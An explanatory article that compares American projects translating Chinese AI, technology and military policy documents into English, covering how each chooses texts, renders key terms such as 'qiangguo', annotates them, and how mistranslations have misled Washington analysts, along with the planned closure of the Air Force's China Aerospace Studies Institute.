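# The Center for Strategic Translation and other English translation projects on Chinese AI policy

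## The five projects and who runs them

Chinese authorities publish their laws, plans and technical standards on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly in Chinese. Many of the people who debate these documents in Washington cannot read Chinese and rely on English translations, a large share of which come from five American projects. DigiChina is based at Stanford University. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, publishes a translation series. Interpret: China is part of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Center for Strategic Translation (CST) began as a small nonprofit venture, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) is part of the US Air Force.

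All five projects began in 2017 or later, and two have recently been through upheaval. CST's director now works at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank in New York, on a project with nearly the same mission. CASI's civilian staff expect to be gone by spring 2027.

### What the projects replace

Open-source analysis is the study of a government through what it and its scholars publish, without secret sources. During the Cold War, the US government paid for much of the raw material. Its Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) gathered and translated world news coverage and other open material for half a century, according to the Federation of American Scientists notice *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)*. Scholars outside government could read much of its output. The Open Source Center took over from FBIS in 2005, and in 2015 the Central Intelligence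 Agency renamed it the Open Source Enterprise and folded it into a new digital directorate. The translating continued, but the public had already lost its subscription access at the end of 2013.

Some analysts want that access restored. Morris (2026) proposes in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that a body such as the Library of Congress publish translated foreign news, articles and textbooks at taxpayers' expense, as FBIS once did.

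The other ways of learning about Chinese politics narrowed too, leaving outside scholars with the published record. Those trained in the 1990s and 2000s could run field surveys, interview Party officials and work in Chinese archives. By the time CST opened in 2022, its director was telling City Journal's *Parsing China* that outsiders could not get into most archives, officials no longer gave interviews and even visas were hard to get.

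Beijing can restrict that as well. On February 8, 2025, China's internet regulator issued measures that forbid people to post military secrets online, or undisclosed details of weapons tests, drills, deployments and unit structures. Morris also finds that textbooks from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, are growing scarcer, and that the PLA has reorganized since it wrote many of the existing ones. Outsiders therefore have to guess how AI and autonomous weapons fit into Chinese campaign planning. Morris puts most of the blame on the PLA, so a revived FBIS would solve only part of the problem, since it could only circulate what China publishes.

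### Kinds of text, and how much each one counts

A professor's proposal and a binding regulation can look alike in English translation, since both have numbered articles and may have "law" or "measures" in the title. Readers therefore need to know a text's authoritativeness, meaning how far it represents the Chinese leadership's views. Seven kinds of text come up often in work on AI and security.

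| Kind of text | Who writes it | What a reader can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Law or regulation | The legislature, the cabinet or a ministry | Rules that bind companies and officials |
| Draft for comment | A regulator, legislature or standards committee | What officials are considering; it may change or never take effect |
| Technical standard | A standards committee, often with company engineers | How firms can meet a rule in practice; many standards are voluntary |
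| Scholars' draft | Academics | Ideas in the legal debate, with no legal force |
| Leader's speech | Xi Jinping or another senior figure | Priorities that officials must act on, usually with little detail |
| Think-tank essay | Researchers and professors | One author's view, sometimes close to official thinking and sometimes an attempt to change it |
| PLA textbook | Military academies and research institutes | How the PLA teaches its officers to think about war; not a war plan |

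Drafts for comment can mislead readers because they are often translated into English first, while the news is fresh. In April 2023 China's internet regulator proposed requiring providers of generative AI to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The version it adopted in July required them only to take effective measures to improve that accuracy. Anyone who still cites the April translation would make China's rules sound stricter than they are.

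A text can also carry political weight without legal force. A speech by Xi creates no enforceable duty for a software company, but it can set priorities for thousands of officials. Essays are harder to classify. CST held a panel on what outsiders can and cannot learn about politics from the writings of Chinese intellectuals, and published highlights as *Understanding China’s Establishment*. The speakers included a co-director of Interpret: China and the historian David Ownby, whose website Reading the China Dream publishes translations of such writers.

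### The university and think-tank projects

DigiChina started in 2017 at New America, a Washington think tank, and moved to Stanford in 2021. It covers Chinese technology policy and so became an early source of English translations of China's data and AI rules. Its head, Graham Webster, said in 2025 that translation had become less central to the project, so its earlier work may now be more useful than its current output to someone tracking new regulations.

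CSET is a research center with a permanent in-house translation team. Georgetown opened the center in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI. Ben Murphy leads the translation team. He also created and maintains the public *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* with help from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET data project. A permanent team matters in this field because a project that depends on one scholar tends to slow down when that scholar gets busy.

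CSIS launched Interpret: China in February 2022 and tied it closely to the Washington policy world. In 2024, CSIS listed two directors for the project: Jude Blanchette, who held the think tank's chair in China studies, and Seth Jones, who ran its international security program. It also listed one supporting fellow and one program manager. The project's large advisory board includes academics such as Taylor Fravel of MIT, as well as the newsletter writer Bill Bishop and John Culver, a retired member of the US National Intelligence Council.

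### The Air Force's institute

The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) is the only one of the five inside the government. The Air Force began supporting it in 2017 under Air University, its professional military education system. CASI's analysts study what its staff call "everything that flies" in China, along with the industry behind it. An undated Air University fact sheet, *China Aerospace Studies Institute*, describes a staff of eight who all read and speak Chinese, and lists primary-source research and translation among the priorities that the Air Force's chief of staff set for them.

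The institute's translation series, "In Their Own Words", includes English translations of the 2013 and 2020 editions of *Science of Military Strategy*, a standard PLA text. In March 2026 CASI added *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, on the missile force. Mattis and Nye (2026), in *China is Watching Us. Is the U.S. Air Force Still Watching China?*, report that nearly 80,000 people visited CASI's website in 2025 and downloaded more than 50,000 reports. CASI did this work with a civilian staff of ten.

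Those ten are now losing their jobs because Air University has decided to close CASI. CASI announced the decision on its website on September 22, 2026. The notice has since disappeared from the site, but the Chinese news outlet Guancha covered it the next day. 山猫 (2026), in *经费停拨，美军对华智库CASI将正式关闭* ("Funding stopped, US military's China think tank CASI to close"), reported that every post at the institute would lose its funding on October 1. Staff would try to meet their commitments and keep publishing until March 2027. They had cancelled the tenth-anniversary celebration planned for February.

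The Air Force disputes that it is closing CASI and says service members are continuing the mission, but CASI's director, Brendan Mulvaney, says the move effectively ends the institute, according to Scanlon (2026), *Air Force, civilian staff dispute status of China Aerospace Studies Institute*. The staffing supports Mulvaney's account. Mattis and Nye count two master sergeants and a deputy's post that has been vacant for more than a year, and Mulvaney told reporters that civilians had always done all the research. The institute could continue in name, but it is hard to see how that staff would translate a military textbook.

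Mulvaney does not see the cut as a judgment of CASI's work. Air University exists mainly to teach officers, and CASI has no students. Defenders of the decision could add that think tanks already publish plenty of research on the Chinese military. Mattis and Nye say, however, that no outside organization translates PLA doctrine on CASI's scale. They belong to the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank that would be an obvious candidate to fill the gap, so they have little reason to understate what outsiders can do.

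On November 4, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on China asked the Air Force for a briefing and warned that it might end up buying the same expertise from costly contractors, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Khanna Seek Answers on Air Force Changes* (2026). Two days later, Scanlon's *Lawmakers press Air Force on civilian cuts at China aerospace institute* (2026) still described the decision as one to cut all the civilians.

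### CST's argument for translation

CST was the last of the five to appear. The American Governance Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes the magazine *Palladium*, launched it in November 2022 with the essayist Tanner Greer as director. Greer argued for the center in *Palladium*'s *Why We Need the Center for Strategic Translation*. The article promotes his own project in a magazine from the same foundation, but it gives a fuller argument than most such projects offer for their existence.

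Greer argues that the Communist Party's leaders cannot direct its roughly 96 million members in secret. They use Party slogans, which are fixed phrases that convey a judgment or priority through speeches, directives and propaganda so that local officials can act on it. Because members need to learn these phrases, the leadership publishes them constantly, and foreigners can read them too.

Greer's example comes from the Party Congress of October 2022, where Xi told members that China had entered a period in which "strategic opportunities, risks, and challenges are concurrent". This bland line is significant because of the phrases it replaced. Mao had judged the age to be one of "war and revolution", so his government armed guerrillas abroad and built factories deep inland. Deng Xiaoping judged it to be one of "peace and development" and put economic growth ahead of military modernization.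 From 2002 the Party added that the first two decades of the century were a "period of important strategic opportunity", when China could grow strong through globalization. Greer argues that, given this history, Xi was telling members to stop planning for a peaceful world. Greer concedes that the full meaning will emerge only as lower officials turn the phrase into policy.

The second half of the argument is that a few specialists used to make China policy, but now people from finance, trade law, the armed forces and politics do too. Most of these newcomers have neither the language nor the background to decode a slogan. Greer thinks specialists who resent them are shortsighted, since specialists had always insisted that China mattered to everyone. But close reading of Party documents, the remedy for closed archives, makes the field even harder to enter. CST's answer was to give generalists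 the documents specialists use, with enough explanation to make them readable.

Greer had a personal reason to want this. He had made a living condensing academic work on China into 2,000-word articles, so his readers were getting a summary of scholars' summaries of Chinese documents. Translation removes most of these layers of summary, but a generalist who cannot follow a speech without CST's notes still depends on CST's reading of it. Because the speech is on the same page as the notes, another specialist can check them against it.

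Greer's confidence that foreigners will not lose access to the texts that matter is a weaker point. It is reasonable for slogans aimed at 96 million people, but it fits badly with Morris's account of military publishing, where the PLA can train its officers without letting outsiders see the textbook.

Greer named DigiChina, Interpret: China, CASI, CSET and Reading the China Dream as teams that had seen the need before CST. He thought CST could add explanation, along with seminars to train young journalists, graduate students and government analysts. The seminars seem to have progressed slowly. In the spring of 2024, CST's website listed their planned start as the summer of 2023 in one paragraph and the summer of 2024 in another.

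### From CST to the Council on Foreign Relations

At that point CST still belonged to the American Governance Foundation. Greer is now deputy director of CFR's Open Source Observatory, under Rush Doshi, who directs CFR's China Strategy Initiative. CFR announced the observatory at an event launching the initiative. Kurt Campbell took part while he was deputy secretary of state, so the launch fell between February 2024 and January 2025. CFR planned to acquire, digitize and translate "vast quantities" of Chinese material and make it public.

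CFR did not mention CST in the announcement, and the date and terms of the move remain unclear, but there is little doubt that the China Open Source Observatory continues CST's project. The observatory's *About Us* promises to give "statesmen and scholars" the tools to interpret the Chinese party-state, in sentences that match CST's old mission statement almost word for word. Its home page keeps CST's motto, "China darkens as it climbs in power." *Tanner Greer*, a biography on the Foreign Policy Research Institute's site, goes straight from Greer's years as a journalist to the observatory with no mention of CST in between, as if the two were one institution. It is not clear whether CFR took over CST's library and glossary, or whether either will stay online, so anyone who relies on a CST translation may want to save a copy.

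The observatory differs from CST far more in scale than in mission. CST chose documents a few at a time and wrote an introduction for each. In 2026 CFR described the observatory as a project to use AI to digitize, translate and analyze ten thousand Chinese government texts, many of them influential books and manuals that had existed only on paper. Engineers from Anthropic and Google helped adapt language models to the task, and the project rates the resulting accuracy as near perfect. CFR expected to release the first thousand volumes that spring, free and searchable. On its program page, *Inside China*, CFR now describes the acquiring, digitizing and translating as already done, but doesn't say how many texts the public can read.

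## Which texts each project chooses, and where they overlap

Even ten thousand digitized books would be a small part of what Chinese ministries, universities and military presses publish, so every translation project leaves most of it out. The five projects choose their texts in quite different ways, and someone who reads only one will get a lopsided picture of Chinese AI policy.

### How the projects pick texts

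CSIS publishes its criteria for Interpret: China. The staff consider five things:

- who wrote and published a text, and how well regarded they are
- how widely others cite it
- whether it shows the range of debate on a topic
- whether it gives the official line, or a new argument that might affect policy
- whether its author means to signal a position to audiences at home or abroad

Outside specialists help choose the texts. CSIS does not rank the criteria, and almost anything by a well-connected author would meet at least one, since a text can qualify by following the official line or by departing from it. The criteria are therefore more useful for explaining why a text is in the collection than why another is missing.

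CSET chooses texts about technology and its bearing on security. It also takes translation requests from the public through a form on its website. The form helps people who already know that a particular Chinese document exists, who are probably specialists and journalists.

Greer told City Journal that CST's selection process is "fairly informal". The team begins with a question, such as what lessons the Party drew from the Soviet collapse, and reads dozens of essays by Chinese academics. Greer prefers academics without formal power because they can write plainly without anyone mistaking their views for policy. The team then commissions translations of the five to eight essays it considers representative. CST chooses official documents from a level or two below the top, because the Party already translates most of what comes out of its congresses. These documents include articles by members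 of the Politburo (the Party's top leadership body), army newspaper editorials and teaching materials for Party schools. The weakness of the essay selection is that readers see only the translated essays, so they have to trust CST's sense of what is typical.

DigiChina and CASI have narrower subjects, which largely determine the texts they choose. DigiChina files its work under tags such as algorithmic governance, data governance and personal information protection, and a major new rule in one of those areas is an obvious candidate for translation. CASI looks for authoritative texts that the PLA uses to teach its officers.

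| Project | Focus | Typical text | AI coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Technology and security | White paper, standard or draft rule | Broad: industry, standards, ethics, a scholars' draft AI law |
| DigiChina | Digital law and regulation | Regulation or draft for comment | Algorithm and generative AI rules; more analysis than translation since 2023 |
| Interpret: China | Elite debate on politics, economics and security | Scholar's essay or leader's speech | Economic effects, US-China relations, commentary on rules |
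| CST | Party ideology and strategy | Essay, book chapter or Party handbook | AI as one of several strategic technologies |
| CASI | The Chinese military and aerospace | PLA textbook | AI in warfare |

### White papers and rules

Someone studying AI policy should probably start with CSET. In November 2023, CSET (2023) picked out seven Chinese white papers on the AI industry that it had translated in full. Six come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, two think tanks under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A private market research firm wrote the seventh.

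These dry documents contain facts that an essay on grand strategy would not include. The standards institute's appendices, for example, list China's current and planned AI standards and describe uses of AI in mass surveillance. In a 2021 paper on "trustworthy" AI, CAICT and a think tank belonging to the e-commerce company JD recommend caution in research on artificial general intelligence. CSET translated that paper within seven weeks, but took more than fifteen months with one on machine learning frameworks, the software engineers use to build models.

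DigiChina has followed the news more closely. When China's internet regulator published draft generative AI rules in April 2023, DigiChina posted a full translation that month, along with expert reactions in *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, so English readers could study the draft before the comment period closed on May 10. Later, the DigiChina newsletter announced mostly analysis: a report on barriers to US-China data flows, an essay on China's data export rules and, in February 2025, a piece on China's new AI safety institute.

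### Two draft AI laws

CSET and DigiChina have each published an English translation of a scholars' draft called "Artificial Intelligence Law". The drafts are different proposals by different people, not two translations of one document.

The draft on DigiChina's site dates from August 2023, a few months after China's cabinet announced that it would work towards an AI law. A team led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui wrote it at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. DigiChina published reactions to the draft in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. Webster warned that its connection to any eventual law was uncertain, and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, called the draft the first step in what would probably be a long process.

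CSET's text came seven months later, from a group of six academics and a CAICT engineer, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment, provided they credit the source and do not unreasonably harm the owner. People whose interests an AI system significantly affects could demand an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI and have a human take part in a new one. Officials could have another operator take over a computing center that ran into serious trouble.

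CSET introduces the scholars' draft of an AI law as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which could easily be mistaken for a government bill. The English subtitle, "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", could also mislead, because the Chinese means a draft that scholars are suggesting. AGORA, a CSET-linked database of AI laws, reuses the translation under a clearer title, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, but lists its status as "proposed", although no legislator had put it forward.

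The choice of draft affects what a reader will expect from Beijing. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the Academy's model law as centralized and precautionary, and the draft by Zhang's group as flexible and tiered. They may not be neutral, since at least four of the five share names with people listed as creators of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, in which Zhou, Cao and colleagues revise the Academy's draft. However, calling that draft "centralized" is hardly praise. Because of the revision, DigiChina's version 1.0 is out of date as a guide to what Zhou Hui's team wants. The team has published version 3.0 in its own multilingual edition.

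Neither draft has become law. According to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, China still has no unified AI law, and regulators instead issue rules for particular technologies and uses. Those rules matter far more than either draft to a company operating in China.

### AI in the Interpret collection

CSIS lists ten texts under Interpret's AI tag, none of them a law, regulation or technical standard. Scholars and think-tank researchers wrote six, and the rest came from officials, state news reports or Party publishers. In one, a labor scholar argues that China needs better welfare and changes to household registration because AI will disrupt jobs. In another, researchers at Tsinghua University consider what the United States and China could usefully discuss after Biden and Xi agreed to AI talks. The tag is loose and also covers an article about who has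 benefited from the war in Ukraine, which CSIS summarizes without mentioning AI.

CSIS's Interpret is more useful for learning how Chinese lawyers argue about a rule. On the 2022 regulations for recommendation algorithms, it offers the regulator's explanation and several legal commentaries, including one built around a dispute between the video company iQIYI and ByteDance. DigiChina translated the regulations themselves, so a reader would want both. Interpret has also kept up with the leadership's priorities, and its more recent texts include reports of Politburo study sessions on AI in April 2025 and on internet governance that November.

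Interpret is also the subject of a 2026 study in the translation journal *Babel*, *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*. The researchers compiled 335 Chinese texts with their English translations. They looked for patterns across genres, topics, authors, sources and tags, examined recurring words in context, and related the results to the history of the period. According to the study, the collection mostly presents China in terms of geopolitical and security competition and economic development, with short periods of increased attention to Taiwan and military tension. Many of the originals express grievance, urgency or worry about threats, and the translations often keep that tone. The researchers conclude that the slant comes more from how an institution selects and frames its texts, which they call "translation-as-curation", than from changes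 in wording.

The ten AI texts fit this fairly well. Most concern economic growth, rivalry or war. Only the Tsinghua piece and the regulator's explanation deal mainly with keeping the technology under control.

Interpret's criteria would produce some of this slant even if nobody intended it. Looking for signals to foreign audiences favors texts on foreign policy and security, and looking at affiliations favors authors close to power. The criterion about the range of debate counteracts this, but only within a topic that somebody has already chosen. None of the criteria concerns the balance of the whole collection. CSIS says it wants to enable "a more objective understanding of China", but even if it translated every text faithfully, its selection could still reflect Washington's concerns.

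It is harder to say how much of the slant comes from Interpret's selection. Interpret chose all 335 texts, so they can't show what it passed over, and Chinese international relations scholars do write a great deal about rivalry with the United States. A better test would compare the collection with untranslated articles from the same journals and years.

The result also does not apply to the other four projects. CASI's texts would certainly show a preoccupation with security, but that is because CASI studies a military. A data regulation on DigiChina contains little grievance for a translator to keep or tone down. CSET and CST use different translators from Interpret, so Interpret's faithful wording does not show whether their translations are faithful.

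### CST's technology texts

From late October 2023 to March 2024, the Center for Strategic Translation's newsletter announced five releases in a row about technology. The texts are mostly about why some countries become powerful and others don't, with AI as a secondary topic.

CST had set the pattern a year earlier with *The Uncertainty of the International Situation and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, an essay by Jin Canrong, a professor of international relations at Renmin University. Jin wrote it in 2019 for a roundtable on the Party slogan "great changes unseen in a century". Jin argues that Britain and the United States dominated the world because they produced the steam engine, electrification and the computer. Jin expects a fourth industrial revolution in new materials, genetic engineering, AI, quantum engineering and new energy, and says China is taking part from the start this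 time. Jin puts the United States in the top tier and China in the second with Europe and Japan, but thinks China will very likely pull ahead of Europe and Japan within ten years.

Jin's essay has a single phrase on AI and more on 5G, so citing it as a Chinese view of AI strategy would be a stretch. CST's introduction also makes Jin sound more triumphant than the essay does. According to the introduction, Jin expects Europe and Japan to drop to the second tier soon, but the essay already places them there, alongside China.

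The Center for Strategic Translation's *General Laws of the Rise of Great Powers* comes from a much better-connected think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which answers to the Ministry of State Security. The translator, Dylan Levi King, writes in ChinaTalk's *CCP Elite on Tech + Great-Power Competition* that the institute is addressing China's leaders, or at least their advisers. The chapter treats population, territory and resources as the basis of national power, and industry and science as the means of using them. According to its short passages on AI, the United States has "overwhelming technical superiority" in AI and other advanced fields, and 59% of the world's AI researchers, while China has made very rapid gains.

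The text on 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, is by Yi Changliang, who heads the editorial board of a journal under China's economic planning agency. Yi uses a formula to measure national strength. As the Center for Strategic Translation (CST) explains in *China's Composite National Strength in 2049*, the formula adds up economic, military and scientific strength and reduces the total for internal turmoil. It then multiplies the result by international prestige, which rises with democratization, and by strategic skill. China scored 43 in 2010 and the United States 200. Yi expects China to reach 240 and the United States 433 by 2049, assuming China keeps imitating foreign technology. CST's editors reasonably doubt the scientific value of these figures and chose to translate Yi's policy recommendations instead, such as abolishing tenure for professors so that only the best scientists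 keep their posts. AI appears with robotics and 3D printing among the technologies that will transform the world economy.

CST also translated excerpts from a book by Wang Huning, a political scientist who later joined the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership body. Wang spent six months in the United States in 1988 and published an account of it, *America Against America*, in 1991. CST's editors find three large questions in the book: how Americans keep order in such a diverse society, whether a culture can survive in a capitalist world market, and where American technological strength comes from. CST translated passages about technology. Someone who knows the book only through these excerpts will think Wang was more preoccupied with technology than he was. The *Babel* researchers' point about selection therefore applies within a single book too.

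CST appears to have translated no Chinese AI regulation. The closest text is its *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025), part of a 2022 national security handbook that a central Party office wrote for Party members. The handbook calls for an early-warning system for technological risks and faster legislation on AI, gene editing, self-driving vehicles, drones and several other technologies. It carries more authority than any professor's essay, but CST published the translation almost three years after the original, when China's generative AI rules had been in force for well over a year. It is best read as evidence of what the Party was telling officials before ChatGPT was released.

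The successor project, CFR's observatory, may have gone further, but CFR's program page does not list the observatory's texts. The observatory emphasizes books and manuals, so regulations do not seem to be a priority.

### Overlap and division of labor

CASI is largely alone among these projects in translating texts on military AI. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* discusses "intelligentized" warfare, the PLA's term for fighting centered on AI and autonomous systems. English readers can compare it with CASI's translation of the 2013 edition to see how the PLA's teaching changed. But the book is a poor guide to which AI systems the PLA has built.

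The projects seem rarely to translate the same AI document, although comparing their full catalogs might turn up some cases. They do translate work from the same Chinese institutions. For example, Interpret has a CAICT white paper on generative AI that is not among the CAICT papers CSET highlighted, and both Interpret and CST have translated work from the Ministry of State Security's think tank. An analyst who finds the same view in two American collections should therefore check whether both texts come from the same Chinese institution.

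The projects also share some people. Murphy, who edited CSET's draft AI law, also contributed to the English version of the Academy's rival draft. Concordia AI organized that translation, and DigiChina says in its editor's note to *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) that it had not checked the translation for accuracy. Citing it as DigiChina's translation would wrongly imply that DigiChina vouches for its accuracy.

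The projects also refer readers to each other's work. CASI points its readers to CSET's translation of China's ethical norms for AI, and CST's introduction to the 2049 text cites an Interpret article on Beijing's timeline for Taiwan. This makes sense with so few translators, but it means a document can go without a good English version if the project that would normally translate it is slow or busy.

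China's rules on ethics reviews for AI research may be an example of this. CSET translated a draft of them. On April 2, 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies issued trial measures that appear to be the final version. Six days later the blogger b2fxxx (2026), in *Chinese Government on AI Ethics*, posted a Google translation, called it "very clumsy" and asked whether any reader knew of a better one. Someone who had only that machine translation and CSET's translation of the draft would struggle to tell whether a difference between them was a change in the rules or a translation error.

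## How the texts are translated and explained

To check a suspected error in a translation, a reader needs the Chinese text, or at least its key terms, and the translator's reasons for choosing the English words. The five projects differ considerably in how much of this they provide, and even more in annotation, which includes everything a project adds to the text, from footnotes to expert commentary.

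### What comes with each translation

The Center for Strategic Translation (CST) adds the most explanation to its translations. A typical page opens with an essay by the editors about the author and the argument. The source details, glossary entries on Party slogans, and full text in Chinese and English follow, with footnotes that supply background few newcomers would have. In one footnote, the editors trace Jin Canrong's fondness for a nineteenth-century "concert" of great powers to Henry Kissinger's *Diplomacy*, because Jin oversaw the Chinese translation of that book.

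CSET presents its translations more plainly. Its version of Xi's *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference* (2024) starts with a neutral one-paragraph summary. CSET then identifies the Chinese publisher, the translator and the editor, and links to both the original page and an archived copy. The translation gives the Chinese for many terms in brackets, so a specialist can quickly check a doubtful phrase. The translator's notes are few and practical. For example, the translator explains that the "four onlys" Xi wants to get rid of refer to judging researchers only by their papers, job titles, degrees and prizes.

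CSET also has a glossary, in which Murphy dates every entry and marks some English names as tentative. The entries cover companies, missiles and medicines as well as policy terms, and most identify the item without discussing its politics.

CSIS puts much of Interpret's explanation in separate articles, in which several named experts comment on a batch of newly translated documents. Subjects have included Starlink and China's manufacturing policy. Readers can see whose opinion they are getting and where the experts disagree. CSIS also warns that translation "often requires subjective judgments" and asks readers to report errors.

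DigiChina pairs major translations with an introduction, and sometimes with a forum where lawyers and other specialists react to a new rule. It also hosts older translations from a blog by the Leiden scholar Rogier Creemers, including one of Zhuang's *Drive Modernization With Informatization* (2016), and warns that it has not edited or double-checked them.

CASI publishes translations of whole books. It translated the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* with its own automated engine rather than human translators, and it warns readers to expect "inconsistencies and errors". Differences in wording between the 2013 and 2020 editions in English might therefore have come from the engine, though a new chapter is still good evidence that the PLA changed its teaching.

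### One word in Xi's speeches

In March 2021 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published part of a speech in which Xi urged scientists to make China the world's main center of science. DigiChina translated it as *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi, 2021), and CST quotes the speech in its glossary. DigiChina translates Xi's goal, 世界科技强国, as "a world S&T superpower", while CST translates it as "a world power in science and technology". The last two characters, *qiángguó*, literally mean "strong country".

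In DigiChina's *Lexicon* entry on the related slogan of a "cyber *qiángguó*", the editors argue that "superpower" captures the scale of the ambition and the idea that only the United States has this status today. They also acknowledge that Chinese has a separate word for superpower, 超级大国, and that a 2016 commentary mentioned Western cyber *qiángguó* "such as the United States", suggesting there were several. They consider "great power" the best alternative, and *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (Doshi, de La Bruyère et al., 2021) uses it. The editors object that China is arguably a cyber great power already, so the phrase does not sound like a goal.

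Murphy used to side with DigiChina. In *Translating Qiangguo into English*, Murphy recalls using "superpower" in a translation of a 2020 Party proposal that contains *qiángguó* 15 times. Foreign policy scholars, including one of Murphy's former professors, objected. Chinese writers use 超级大国 ("superpower") to criticize the United States and, formerly, the Soviet Union, and Party theorists never apply it to China. If Chinese leaders ever called China a 超级大国, it would signal a big change in foreign policy, but English readers would miss the change because they had been seeing "superpower" in translations for years.

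Murphy now uses "world power" for a country's overall standing and "powerhouse" for strength in one field. CSET explains this distinction in a footnote to Xi's 2024 speech.

| Project | Speech | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiChina | Xi, 2018 (published 2021) | 世界科技强国 | world S&T superpower |
| CST | The same | 世界科技强国 | a world power in science and technology |
| CSET | Xi, 2024 | 科技强国 | S&T powerhouse |
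| CSET | Xi, 2024 | 强国 | world power |

Murphy has the better argument, because "superpower" suggests a Cold War contest between two blocs, while "powerhouse" suggests a country that is very good at something, which is closer to how Xi describes the goal in 2024. But as Murphy admits, the rule keeps English readers from seeing that Xi is using the same word. It also makes CSET's "world power" look like CST's, although "world" translates the Chinese 世界 in CST's phrase and was added by the translator in CSET's. Someone who searched English translations for "world power" to track Xi's ambitions would be counting two different expressions.

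The translator's own preference may not decide such things. Murphy is the first of five translators credited on DigiChina's "superpower" version.

Other differences between the Chinese and English versions of that speech probably matter more than the word "superpower" to someone studying how Beijing reacted to American export controls. DigiChina has no notes on them, but it printed the Chinese text under the English, so anyone who reads both can find them. Xi told the scientists that China cannot get core technologies by asking, buying or begging (要不来、买不来、讨不来). DigiChina's English has the milder warning that these technologies "may not be available when needed". Xi also warned of a widening gap (差距拉大), presumably with more advanced countries, where DigiChina has only "a mounting, severe challenge".

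### What a glossary entry adds

Near the start of the same speech, Xi mentions a "new round of S&T revolution and industrial revolution", in DigiChina's translation. Most newcomers would take this phrase for padding.

The Center for Strategic Translation's glossary entry *New Round of Techno-Scientific Revolution and Industrial Transformation* explains the Party's name for the fourth industrial revolution that Jin wrote about. According to the editors, Chinese leaders believe this revolution has already begun. The phrase entered the Party's vocabulary in 2013, at one of the first Politburo study sessions that Xi organized. The hope behind it goes back to Mao, who wanted to leapfrog the usual stages of development, and in the 1980s many Chinese intellectuals thought information technology could power the country's rise. From 2016 the Party began to build its industrial policy around high technology.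 This history lets readers see that the phrase is part of the Party's case for spending on AI and chips.

But the entry also contains a mistake that readers could catch only with another source. It presents the quotation from Xi as instructions to "cadres" in a 2021 essay. DigiChina identifies it as part of a speech on May 28, 2018, to members of China's national academies of science and engineering, and a note at the end of the Chinese text confirms this. Xi spoke when the Trump administration was showing more willingness to cut China off from key components, but a reader who relied on CST's date could easily think he was responding to the events of the next three years. DigiChina also got the day wrong at first, but published a correction.

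### Does annotation steer the reader?

The way CST explains a text can clearly affect the impression readers get. Its entry describes China's interest in new technology as a "fixation" and mentions the threat to the existing global order in the first paragraph. The economic motive, that China's old growth model was running out, comes much later. Another editor could have left a calmer impression by presenting the same facts in the opposite order. *Babel* attributes the slant it found in Interpret to framing as well as selection, and CST's pages contain far more framing than Interpret's translations do.

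Greer replies in *Palladium* that "translation is not enough" for the newcomers he wants to reach. Two speakers on the Center for Strategic Translation's panel about Chinese intellectuals supported this view from experience. Nadège Rolland of the National Bureau of Asian Research said that readers also need the subtext and the allusions. David Ownby said that translators often start out thinking that getting every word right will get the document right, which he called "simply not true". For any substantial text, he reads about five others on the same subject.

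This argument is good for slogans but weaker for regulations, where a short summary and a few notes like CSET's are often enough. Jude Blanchette of CSIS said at the same panel that newcomers sometimes notice what the China specialists' "little priesthood" misses. This is a reason for restraint, since newcomers are less likely to do so if an editor has already told them what to notice. It may therefore be wise to read a CST translation before its introduction.

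### Bad readings in Washington

In November 2020 the State Department's policy planning staff quoted Xi as seeking "a future where we will win the initiative and have the dominant position", and used the line as evidence that China wants global hegemony. In *Translation Matters*, the Harvard political scientist Johnston points out that the Chinese is a list: win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future. It is also a stock phrase, which he found Chinese writers using about high technology in Hunan province, students' education and the cure for laziness in young officials.

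The scholar Hal Brands had cited the State Department's version in arguing that the debate over China's intentions was growing stale. CSIS deserves some credit for publishing Johnston's article, since Brands sits on Interpret's advisory board. Johnston claims only that this phrase cannot settle the question of China's aims, not that the correct translation proves them modest. He wants experts to routinely check the translations of key concepts.

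The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American arms control group, found worse errors in US intelligence work. *New Questions About U.S. Intelligence on China* (2005) described one case, and the group's analyst Gregory Kulacki covered that case and others in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* a year later. The National Air and Space Intelligence Center had quoted a Chinese military source as saying that China "will" follow foreign satellite technology and the "military use of space" while developing antisatellite weapons.

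Kulacki (2006), in *Lost in Translation*, traced the quotation to the last sentence of a journal article by three instructors at a missile academy. They had written that China "should" develop such weapons and follow progress in space arms control, so that it could decide in time how to respond. The American version presented this recommendation as a plan, translated "arms control" as "military use of space", and left out the final clause, which showed that China had not yet decided. The worry was still reasonable, because the instructors did recommend the weapons and China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in January 2007. But the English text hid the link the instructors saw between the weapons and arms control talks.

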